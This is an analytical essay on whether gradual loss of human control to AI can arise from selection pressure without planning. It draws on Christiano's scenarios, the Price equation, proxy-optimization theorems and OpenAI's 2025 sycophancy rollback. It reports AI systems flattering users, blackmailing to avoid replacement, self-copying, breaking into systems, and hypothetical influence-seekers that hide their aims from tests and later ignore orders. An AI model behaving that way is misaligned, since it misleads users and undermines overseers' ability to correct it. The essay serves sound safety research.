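# Does gradual loss of control to AI need systems that plan, or is selection pressure enough?

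## The objection that no chatbot intends harm, and what it must show

Gradual loss of control is a slow decline in people's ability to steer their institutions and their future. The idea, which goes by several names, describes a world in which companies, governments and households hand over more and more decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems and later find that they cannot change the direction things have taken. It differs from the familiar takeover story, in which one machine outwits its makers and seizes power. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a similar distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust in the systems, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for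 anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, the AI systems themselves evade or oppose oversight.

Many people dismiss the idea of gradual loss of control to AI because, unlike a planned takeover, it has no obvious villain. They argue that a chatbot wants nothing and plans nothing, so it is hard to see what would be taking control from whom. The usual reply is that training, product tests and markets each keep whatever scores well on some measure, so harmful behavior that happens to score well can spread without anyone planning it. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the objection claims, which varies among the people who make it.

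### Proxy, selection, planning and horizon

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot to judge a plan for opening a café. One version points out that the rent will use up the profits. Another calls the plan exciting and suggests names. The company gives each version to half of its users and counts how often they press the thumbs-up button. The flattering version gets more presses, so the company keeps it, builds a few variants of it and runs the test again.

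The thumbs-up count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something valued but hard to measure, in this case whether the advice helped. The repeated test is a form of selection, in which the company scores different variants, uses the scores to choose which to keep or copy, and then repeats the process. Selection pressure is how strongly the score determines that choice. A company that relies only on the count applies more selection pressure than one that also reads the conversations. The horizon is how far into the future effects still count toward a score or a decision. Here it is a few seconds, so the score will not change if the café fails after eighteen months.

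Planning means choosing an action by predicting its consequences and comparing them with a goal. The chatbot would be planning if it predicted that praise would win the thumbs-up and that the thumbs-up would keep its version in service, and gave praise for that reason. But the flattering version spreads whether or not the chatbot does this. The company's staff do plan, but they aim for a higher rating, and none of them wishes the café owner any harm. Because the case is invented, it shows only that the explanation is coherent, and evidence is needed to establish how often real products follow the pattern.

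### The objection at its strongest

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a strong version of the objection. He thinks the word "goal" covers two very different things. Evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive, while digital systems have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self. In his view, language models, the systems behind chatbots, want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and without a question to answer they will "just sit there impassively until the end of time." In an essay for Human Progress, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, he adds that no chess program resists being switched off one move before mate, and that language models are just as indifferent.

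In some well-known tests, models lied, blackmailed or copied themselves. Boudry regards this as role-play, in which a model given a story of office intrigue continues it with the things that scheming people say. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) supports him with details that popular retellings leave out. In one much-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep robots out. The researchers had instructed the model to hire a person, supplied the account and a false name, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. In another, the testers told a chatbot to reach its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, then let it find out that it would be shut down.

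This is fair criticism of the stories, but it does not quite establish the complete indifference Boudry argues for. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible," meaning that the evidence leans toward the trait but has serious weaknesses.

Boudry's other argument concerns selection itself, and it makes his version stronger than older ones. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never acquired a survival instinct. Evidence of selection in AI development would weaken that argument. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that such selection occurs but deny that it has to favor selfish or domineering systems. Dog breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding,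 so meekness spreads. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release, and GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild. On this view, AI is a domesticated species whose breeders have foresight. Boudry argued again in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), for Quillette, that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

He and Friederich also concede that "domesticated" does not mean "safe," since an army could breed AI systems for killing. He lists obsequiousness among the traits people select for in ChatGPT, and he acknowledges that a virus can wreak havoc without wanting to kill anyone.

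These concessions also bear on Boudry's claim about deception. He writes that a moth with false eyes on its wings has no idea what it is doing, yet the deception is real because the genes behind it spread when it works. A chatbot has no such stake, he argues, because its future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. That seems right for a single chatbot in a single conversation but wrong for a habit of flattery, at least in the café example, where the company keeps and copies the flattering version because the flattery worked. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems do not face survival pressure. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will acquire an instinct to stay alive, but selection on parameters is enough to produce flattery.

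### Two claims inside one objection

Some critics argue that harm requires intent. The computer scientist Walid Saba makes this argument in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, written in the days of GPT-4. He says that to be dangerous, an entity must be able to decide on a harmful goal and devise a plan with subgoals. Before it moves from one subgoal to the next, it must know that it has achieved the last one, which requires telling what is now true from what is not. Saba argues that language models cannot do this and so cannot be dangerous.

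The premise about capability is outdated. Even Quanta Magazine, which is skeptical of scary stories about AI, describes current AI agents as carrying out multistep plans. A larger problem is that Saba reserves the word "dangerous" for entities that decide to do harm, which excludes hurricanes and misused knives even though they cause it. He also concedes that people may be gullible enough to trust everything a chatbot tells them, and that this can hurt them. So even if he is right that no chatbot intends harm, that doesn't settle how much harm chatbots could cause.

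Critics who have restated the objection since then mostly avoid claiming that harm needs intent, and it is hard to find a careful critic who holds that view once it is spelled out. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, complains that the AI industry reads intentions into whatever its models do. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, discuss an Anthropic model that blackmailed an employee to avoid replacement and OpenAI models that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. They call language models "plot extenders," which carry a story forward and cannot step back to question it or take responsibility for it, but they still think the models pose real risks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that a system with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic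 effects even if it is "just role-playing."

The other claim, which is much harder to dismiss, is that unplanned processes do harm, but only a system that foresees correction and resists it can cause a *lasting* loss. If the café company learns what its ratings have done, it can change the measure, retrain the model or withdraw the product, and the chatbot will not resist. Some people who take AI risk very seriously hold similar views. Uuk and colleagues write that a system which actively resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is merely unpredictable. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that people could lose power without any AI system seeking it, but rates those paths "a lot less worrying" than the ones with power-seeking AI.

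Answering this requires showing that something other than the AI system can block the repair, or that people stop noticing the need for it or stop wanting it. Examples of flattering chatbots alone don't show this. Boudry's breeders must be able to see a bad trait and want to be rid of it. Obsequiousness is an awkward case for him because customers like it.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

The best-known attempt at such an answer is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019). Christiano thinks failure will probably look different from a malicious machine taking its creators by surprise, and he describes it in two parts.

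He begins by distinguishing goals that can be measured quickly from goals that can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. Trial and error can't help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether her victory would bring about the society he hopes for. It is similarly better suited to reducing reported crimes than actual crimes, and to increasing wealth on paper than real control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies for reaching measurable goals, while progress on the others still depends on people understanding what they are doing and why.

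In the decline Christiano calls "going out with a whimper," companies, police forces and legislatures are all guided by proxies, and strong enough optimization makes those proxies diverge from what people wanted. A police force that must reduce complaints and make the public feel safer ends up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. For a while people notice and respond with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. Then the system grows too complex for human reasoning to repair, and fixes come from trial and error against some easily measured objective. Eventually, large attempts at reform meet resistance from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals." States that try to slow the process fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer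 for some time.

No AI system in this story plans to take control, but one of Christiano's ways of winning Bob's vote does involve planning, by the definition above, toward a small and nearby goal. It builds a model of Bob's behavior and searches it for actions that will produce the vote. Resistance to reform comes from the whole arrangement of firms, states and automated systems, each defending its own measure. The story is therefore a direct argument against the claim that lasting loss of control needs a machine that resists. Christiano offers no data or formal model, so it remains an argument rather than a finding, and it depends almost entirely on the stage at which fixing bad measures becomes too hard for human reasoning. People have replaced bad measures before, and he admits that in the short run the forces at work would not look very different from corporate lobbying.

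The second part concerns influence-seeking, which is behavior that tends to preserve or expand a system's own power or reach, whether or not the system represents that as a goal. Training tests a vast number of policies (rules that turn situations into actions) and keeps the ones that perform well. Once policies understand the world well enough, some may seek influence, and these will also perform well because that is how they gain influence. The training score cannot distinguish them from policies that simply do the job. If a test for niceness is added, their best strategy is to seem nice. Such systems remain useful while people could still recover from a widespread failure of automation. When a war or a serious cyberattack removes that ability, the systems no longer have a reason to behave well. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang," but he also describes a quiet version in which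 leaders give orders and their automated institutions ignore them.

Christiano says that he does not know how often training would produce policies like these. One reason for fear is that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies successful policies little by little, so it might arrive at roughly the right behavior before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to be an advantage.

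Boudry and Friederich argue that a system that hides its selfishness to pass the breeder's test must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. A properly Darwinian account would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, with no designer ever reacting, and they know of no good reason to expect that. This counts against selfishness emerging through slow breeding, but less against Christiano's account, which needs no build-up over generations of products, only a wide search that at some stage of training happens to find a policy that hides its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich set aside catastrophes that arise this way as not Darwinian.

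The two parts reinforce each other. A society that no longer understands or controls what its institutions are doing, as in the whimper, is badly placed to notice influence-seekers, and Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that no longer pursues the proxy at all. But the two parts bear on the objection differently. In the bang, the worse danger is still a system that waits for its moment, and selection explains how people might end up with one. Only the whimper is meant to show how control could be lost permanently without such a system.

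### Definitions that settle the matter too early

Part of the disagreement comes from how terms are defined. Uuk and colleagues, whose review appeared in October 2026, say that loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behavior. They identified eight properties in published accounts of how this might happen, including agency, strategic deception and autonomous replication, and graded the evidence for each. They also call autonomy "a necessary condition for loss of control to occur," but their review excludes passive pathways. They acknowledge that their definition allows for loss of control without power-seeking, and say they chose the power-seeking kind because they consider it the most severe and the least reversible. Their overall verdict, "weakly plausible," is therefore not evidence for or against gradual loss of control. A reader who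 treats their statement about autonomy as a finding accepts the objection before looking at any evidence.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a preprint dated July of the same year, start from the people and not from the machine. Control, for them, is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. It requires four things:

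- the capacity to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- enough agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

If any of these fails, people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. The café owner is a small example. She can still decide and act, but her sensing has failed because the chatbot told her the plan was sound. Systems far below superintelligence (intelligence well beyond human level) can cause such losses, and Chin and colleagues add that the potential for them has existed for a long time.

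That last remark raises the opposite problem. If people have been losing control in this sense for as long as they have had unreliable advisers, the gradual thesis is true but rather uninteresting. Chin and colleagues reduce this problem by insisting that control has levels and always belongs to someone in particular, so a loss at a lower level need not lead to a loss at a higher one. For example, a thousand café owners could be misled without civilization as a whole losing control.

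The older literature leaned toward the first kind of definition. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, gathered in September 2024. A considerable share of these tied AI beyond human control to consciousness, awareness, autonomy or some other inner state, and few looked at infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Under such definitions, a process without a mind could hardly count as a loss of control, whatever its effects.

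Uuk and colleagues take a scale from earlier work by Stix and others that avoids both problems because it grades the outcome, whatever the cause. The scale measures severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard the consequences are to interrupt. Loss of control is "bounded" if severity is high and persistence is low, and "strict" if both are high. The serious dispute is over whether an unplanned process can lead to strict loss of control.

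That dispute contains three questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether selection without planning can produce harmful behavior. Boudry's own remark about obsequiousness suggests that it can, though he was not reporting a measurement. The second is whether selection can then spread the behavior through products, companies and institutions, when the people doing the selecting have foresight and might prefer to stop it. The third is whether selection can make the result irreversible without an AI system that foresees correction and works to prevent it. If the answer is yes to the first two and no to the third, then harm does not require intent, but most of what Boudry cares about still holds, because people could undo all of the damage even if there were a great deal of it.

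## How selection can serve a measure without foresight

Whether selection without planning can produce harmful behavior is partly a matter of arithmetic. Each round consists of variation, scoring and retention, in which the scores determine which variants stay or how many copies they leave. The process then repeats. Someone may have designed it carefully, but no step requires anyone to predict what the surviving variants will do later.

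*From Beethoven to Beyoncé* describes DarwinTunes, an experiment that applied mutation and selection to music. Random mutation altered short melodic loops, and listeners' preferences determined which loops had descendants. None of the listeners composed anything, but over the generations the harmonies and rhythms came close to those that people commonly find pleasing in Western pop.

### Three chatbot styles

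Suppose the company from the café example offers chatbots in plain, warm and gushing styles, with flattery levels of 0, 1 and 2. Each style gets a third of this month's new users. By the end of the month, the plain style has kept 50% of its users, the warm style 52% and the gushing style 54%. The company then divides next month's new users in proportion to the number each style kept. Biologists measure fitness in a similar way. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, for example, defines an individual's fitness as the number of its offspring, plus one if the individual survives.

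A style's new share of users is its old share multiplied by its score and divided by the average score. It follows that in one round the average of any trait changes by this amount:

change in average trait = Cov(score, trait) ÷ average score

Cov stands for covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. Here it is the average, across the three styles, of each style's difference from the average score multiplied by its difference from the average flattery level. The plain style is 0.02 below the average score and 1 below the average flattery level, so its product is 0.02. The warm style is average on both, so its product is 0. The gushing style is above both averages by the same amounts that the plain style is below them, so its product is also 0.02. The average of the three products is about 0.0133, and dividing it by the average score of 0.52 gives about 0.026. The average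 flattery level therefore rises from 1 to about 1.026 in one round.

The formula is the Price equation without its second term, which covers changes that happen during copying. George Price derived the equation for genetics and then extended it to every kind of selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, points out that it is an identity and makes no prediction. It follows from the meanings of "share", "score" and "average", so in the chatbot example only the invented percentages could turn out to be false. Some critics compare the equation to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner partly accepts the comparison, but replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that.

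The formula holds for any trait, including one that nobody measures. Suppose the plain style's advice is sound 90% of the time, the warm style's 80% and the gushing style's 60%, and the company records none of this. Soundness has a covariance of −0.002 with the score, so average soundness falls from 76.7% to 76.3% in the first round. Under Robertson's secondary theorem, a version of this result used in genetics, selection changes the inherited part of a trait by that part's covariance with fitness. *The 'algebra of evolution'* discusses the theorem in a study of wild birds.

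Whether the advice gets better or worse depends entirely on the covariance. If the gushing style also gave the soundest advice, the same monthly test would improve the advice, again without anyone intending it. If all three styles were equally sound, soundness would not change. The arithmetic shows that selecting on a measure can lower an unmeasured value, but we need evidence about real chatbots to know whether this happens.

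A fall of about 0.4 percentage points is easy to ignore, but the effect compounds. Each round multiplies the ratio of gushing to plain by 0.54/0.50, or 1.08, so thirty rounds multiply it by about ten.

| Style | Flattery level | Users kept | Sound advice | Share at start | Share after 1 round | Share after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 50% | 90% | 33.3% | 32.1% | 7.0% |
| Warm | 1 | 52% | 80% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 22.7% |
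| Gushing | 2 | 54% | 60% | 33.3% | 34.6% | 70.3% |

By then mean flattery is about 1.63 and advice is sound about 67% of the time. Thirty steps of 0.026 would have taken flattery to 1.77. The actual figure is lower because the covariance shrinks as one style takes over and the mix becomes less even. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) makes the general point that the Price equation covers a single step. Predicting later steps requires knowing the whole distribution of variants and recalculating the covariance at each step.

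If the styles kept 50%, 51% and 52% of their users, gushing would be only about three times as common as plain after thirty rounds. If the company instead gave every new user to the month's winner, gushing would take over at once. Chance can also decide which style wins. In a test of plain against warm with 1,000 users each, plain would come out ahead by luck nearly one time in five. With 100,000 users each, this would practically never happen. A company with a very large audience can therefore select reliably on differences so small that no one reading the conversations would notice them.

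Much of the human intention enters through the term left out of the formula. If the company's engineers trimmed the flattery by 0.026 on average while preparing each month's copies, the mean would stay at 1 in the first round despite the selection. If they instead made every copy a little warmer because they liked it that way, flattery would rise without any selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* warns against overlooking this second possibility. When songs become simpler and easier to sing from one generation of singers to the next, the singers may have simplified them while learning them, rather than listeners having selected the simple ones. A commentary on DarwinTunes similarly objected that real music owes more to guided changes than to random mutation. So a rise in flattery across several versions of a product does not by itself show that selection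 caused it.

### Selection, prediction and control

Raymond Douglas, a researcher who studies agency and optimization, calls this kind of process selective optimization in a post of 12 May 2026, *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*. Something may be very good at bringing about an outcome because a process kept the behavior that led to it, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Douglas uses the term predictive optimization for cases where predictions about how to reach the outcome guide the behavior, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure system.

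Douglas says the division is not perfectly clean and lists mixed cases, including dog breeding, the comparison Boudry and Friederich rely on when they call AI a domesticated species. The breeder predicts, and selection produces the dog's meekness. The chatbot company also combines prediction and selection, but its foresight covers less. A breeder who wants meek dogs looks at meekness itself, while the company looks at how many users stay. Selecting for retention also produces flattery, whether or not anyone at the company has thought about it.

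According to Douglas, people who mistake selection for planning expect the behavior to carry over to new situations better than it will, think somebody intended it, and underestimate how much searching produced it because they can't see any computation. Douglas thinks political extremists who say that "the system" exists to keep them down are often right that things are suspiciously well arranged to hurt them, but wrong to infer a designer. That inference makes them overestimate both human malice and the chance that some group could simply decide to change things. Douglas applies the same reasoning to gradual disempowerment, another name for gradual loss of control, and reports that the usual reply is "nobody wants this so it won't happen". He grants that the reply has a little force, and admits that he doesn't know how to persuade the people who make it.

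Most obviously, selection lacks foresight. Suppose many users of the gushing style leave after a year, when their cafés have failed. A manager who saw this coming might accept a worse figure this month to avoid it. A test that scores each style after one month will keep giving the gushing style more users until the departures appear in the monthly figures. But a manager's plan can only be as good as the manager's understanding of the world, while selection works on actual results and can find things that nobody understands. Douglas mentions elaborate food preparation methods whose benefits even the cooks don't understand.

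Selected behavior can also fail when conditions change. Evolution shaped human drives in a world without contraceptives or ice cream, and in the modern world those drives often don't increase the number of descendants. In machine learning, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and may fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. The paper explains that a finite set of training examples is consistent with many rules, only a few of which are right outside that set. It also acknowledges that trained models often do well on new inputs that resemble the old ones. A commenter on Douglas's post suggested that selection is a special case of prediction, in which the only prediction is that the future will be like the past. This helps explain why selected behavior can look competent for so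 long, but it stretches the word "prediction", since nothing in a colony of bacteria represents the future.

Another commenter pointed out that selection, though it has no foresight, can produce things that predict, perhaps when conditions vary so much that no fixed set of responses scores well. Evolution did this with animals. This possibility matters a great deal once AI systems plan.

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, makes a different distinction from Douglas's, though the two are easy to confuse. For Demski, a selection process can try any of the available options, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path. It can't go back and try another, and each move affects which moves are possible next. A thermostat is also a controller, though it has no foresight. A chess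 program is a controller too, because every move counts in a real game, but it uses selection to choose each move, comparing a large number of options. Douglas lists the same kind of search, in the game Connect Four, as predictive. The two classifications are compatible because the search looks ahead, which is Douglas's criterion, and compares explicit options, which is Demski's.

Demski doesn't formally define selection or control, and a product test on live users doesn't fit either description neatly. The company tries several options and compares them, as in selection. But the trials affect the people in them, and switching to another style next month doesn't help the café owner who has already signed a lease. Demski classifies the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, as control because every choice brings a real gain or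 loss as well as information. Calling a product test "selection" can therefore mislead, because it suggests a private search that ends before the public is affected.

### The dispute over gradient descent

Most of what shapes a language model happens before any product test, during training by gradient descent. This method works on a single model, calculating how a tiny change in each of its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, would affect the score. It then moves all of them slightly in the direction that improves the score. Douglas lists gradient descent as selective, but a reader objected in the comments that selection needs a varied population in which some members are culled and the rest multiply, while gradient descent has no pool of candidates to compete or be rejected. Another reader replied that gradient descent can be seen as choosing among all the small steps available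 from the current position, and that, like natural selection, it works locally with little or no foresight.

The mathematics partly supports the second reader. The covariance in the Price equation equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best straight line relating score to trait. In the chatbot example that is 2/3 times 0.02, which again gives 0.0133. Gradient descent moves each parameter by a step size multiplied by a slope, so the step size corresponds to the variance in a population. Frank (2025) works this out in general in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. As the variants in a population cluster around their average, the slope across the population becomes the ordinary gradient at a single point, which leaves the rule for updating one model. On this view, natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning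 algorithms have the same structure and differ in how they obtain its parts.

In *Direct From Darwin*, a philosopher's attempt to derive such algorithms from evolutionary theory, Grimmer (2026) calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". The law sorts an algorithm into parts but doesn't reveal what sort of population, with what kind of reproduction and mortality, would behave that way. Grimmer finds that gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving asexual population if one adds random noise whose form depends on the mutation rate and on how the population's variance changes from one generation to the next. The popular optimizer Adam needs both this noise and a change to its momentum term, which carries over the direction of earlier steps. Gradient descent and evolution are therefore related, but much of the training that companies do is not literally evolution.

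Recent work on evolution strategies complicates the other side's account of selection. These methods make randomly altered copies of a model, score them, and shift the original toward the alterations that did relatively well, all without calculating gradients. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first use of this approach to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) compared the copies with the original. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a model with seven billion parameters, on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 rounds, with thirty altered copies in each round. Partway through, the share of copies that beat the original fell to zero, but the original kept improving.

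A breeder who kept only animals that were better than their parents would have had to stop at that point. Dailey and colleagues explain that once a model is fairly good, almost any random change of that size makes it worse, but some changes do less harm than others, and those differences indicate which direction is promising. Averaging over the thirty copies then cancels much of the noise. When the researchers followed only the best of the thirty, in a much smaller step, the model still improved, but less. Smaller alterations produced more copies that beat the original, but progress was slower. The improvement here comes from information about relative scores. Whether this counts as selection depends on whether a variant must be kept whole or whether keeping part of what made it different is enough.

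If selection requires variants that exist side by side, the company's monthly choice among three styles qualifies, but gradient descent on a single model does not. This distinction matters little here, because the arithmetic that made the advice worse has a counterpart in gradient descent. When training takes a small step, an unmeasured quality changes by an amount that depends on how much the parameter changes that raise the score also raise or lower that quality. If they mostly lower it, the quality declines, even without a population or planning. Companies also run a slower process around gradient descent that is plainly selection, in which people compare trained models and keep the ones that do best.

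### When pursuing a proxy destroys the value behind it

In the three-style example, average soundness can't fall below 60%, because no style is worse than that. How far it could fall with an endless supply of new styles is a separate question. People often do improve things for a while by pursuing a rough measure, so Goodhart's law, the economists' saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, is too strong if read literally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked under what conditions pursuing such a measure must end badly.

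In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that people care about, such as the quality and diversity of what they read. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. An AI system increases a proxy that includes some of the attributes but omits at least one, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

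Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. This requires no malice toward the omitted attributes. If one were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy, and get a better score, so the process would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100, so the best allocation is 5 for each, a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two values cannot fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 for each of the first two and zero for the others, a total of about 14. Total value rises before it falls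 to that level. In Price equation terms, the covariance between the score and what people value can start positive and turn negative once the easy improvements run out. Good early results are therefore weak evidence about later ones.

Hitting the floor need not be a disaster, since the floor may be high or the attribute unimportant. The second theorem gives a condition for when it is: for any chosen level of value, the set of states that are at least that good and within the available resources must be compact. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds those resources or makes the world worse than the chosen level. Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute yields less and less value per unit of resources as it grows. Compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy can lead to arbitrarily bad results, provided that an omitted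 attribute can fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition misses the point in two ways. First, it doesn't guarantee any loss. Neth imagines a world with two good things, happiness x and beauty y, where value is x + y, neither can go below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y be no more than 20. Compactness holds in this world. Optimizing a proxy that tracks only happiness ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, for a total value of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. Neth credits the gain to the lower bound, which keeps beauty from falling below zero.

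The condition is also too strict, because it rules out any scale of value that has a bottom. Surely a proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by rescaling the same example so that value has a top and a bottom. The ranking of states stays the same, and pursuing happiness alone still ends in the same corner, but compactness now fails.

Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state that is as good as possible, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Together with the first theorem, this implies that pursuing the proxy to the end never gives the best result. Actual Balance is stronger. It holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. When Actual Balance holds, pursuing the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than when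 they started. In the happiness example, it correctly holds for the person who starts with 3 of each and correctly fails for the one who starts with 2.

Neth's conditions are easier to apply to the chatbots. Actual Balance would hold if advice today is at least somewhat sound, and if a world with the most unsound advice possible would be worse than the present one, however many users stayed. Most people would probably accept both. Retention tends to go with things users value rather than being one of them, but Neth notes that the first theorem also covers this kind of proxy.

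The theorems don't show how close any real company comes to the end of the process. They assume a search that finds every available trade-off, and they describe the long run without specifying how long it takes to get there. A company choosing among a few styles each month is running a much weaker search. NeurIPS's 2020 meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper was favorable on the whole but recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. That concern still seems fair. Maier and colleagues draw a more alarming conclusion from similar mathematics. They argue that because nobody can locate a proxy's breaking point in advance, developers need a limit in principle on how far they optimize general-purpose AI.

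One alternative to a fixed limit is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that each round brings an improvement if people choose the attributes that matter most at the moment, let the system work on those for a short time and then choose again. This requires a system that wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't hinder them when they adjust the proxy. Neth objects that it also requires people to know how much every attribute matters in every state, and if they could measure that, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests the more modest policy of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better measure. People then have to notice the breaking point only after they pass it, instead of finding it beforehand. Neth says even this can be hard because the effects may come late or have other causes. For example,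 the café owner could tell the company that its chatbot gives bad advice, but she was pleased with the advice when she got it, and when her café closes she may blame the rent instead.

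## What user feedback and product tests have selected for in chatbots

The café owner's thumbs-up is a made-up example, but OpenAI has explained in some detail how real ones affect a model. It was under pressure to explain because in April 2025 a new version of ChatGPT flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### From a thumbs-up to a new model

User reactions can influence a chatbot's training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the company gives a model a prompt, scores its answers, and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished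 model behaves.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can supply the last of these signals, as can head-to-head comparisons, in which ChatGPT users choose the better of two answers. ChatGPT ran these comparisons millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. OpenAI relied heavily on these choices to train early versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, but those versions did not improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning. This means users were mostly rewarding something other than the abilities those tests measured.

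*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Developers can then use people's choices to score answers that nobody has read.

The other route is the slower selection process that companies run around gradient descent. After training, OpenAI puts each candidate model through automated evaluations, safety checks and hands-on sessions with its own experts. It then runs an A/B test, a live comparison of versions like the one in the café example. Staff look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use each version.

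User approval can influence a chatbot twice, first when developers train candidate models and again when they choose among them with an A/B test. If users approve of flattery, both steps favor it, so the A/B test is a poor check on the training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes what came next. One version, known inside the company as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. This is about the closest public evidence to a direct comparison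 of plain, warm and gushing styles.

OpenAI says the update changed how the model used feedback, how it used its memory of earlier conversations, and how fresh its data was. One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests). OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so its view of the ratings' role is an informed judgment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the internal inquiry similarly concluded that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term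 feedback."

The automated evaluations and the A/B test generally looked good. None of the tests that could delay a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. According to OpenAI, some human testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss sycophancy.

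The two versions matter for Boudry's comparison with dog breeding because they differ on how clearly the breeder, here OpenAI, recognized the trait. OpenAI describes a vague unease about the model, while the employees' version implies that at least some of the staff could name the trait. Either way, the company had to choose between a few people's impressions and favorable figures from users, and it says it launched because of the figures.

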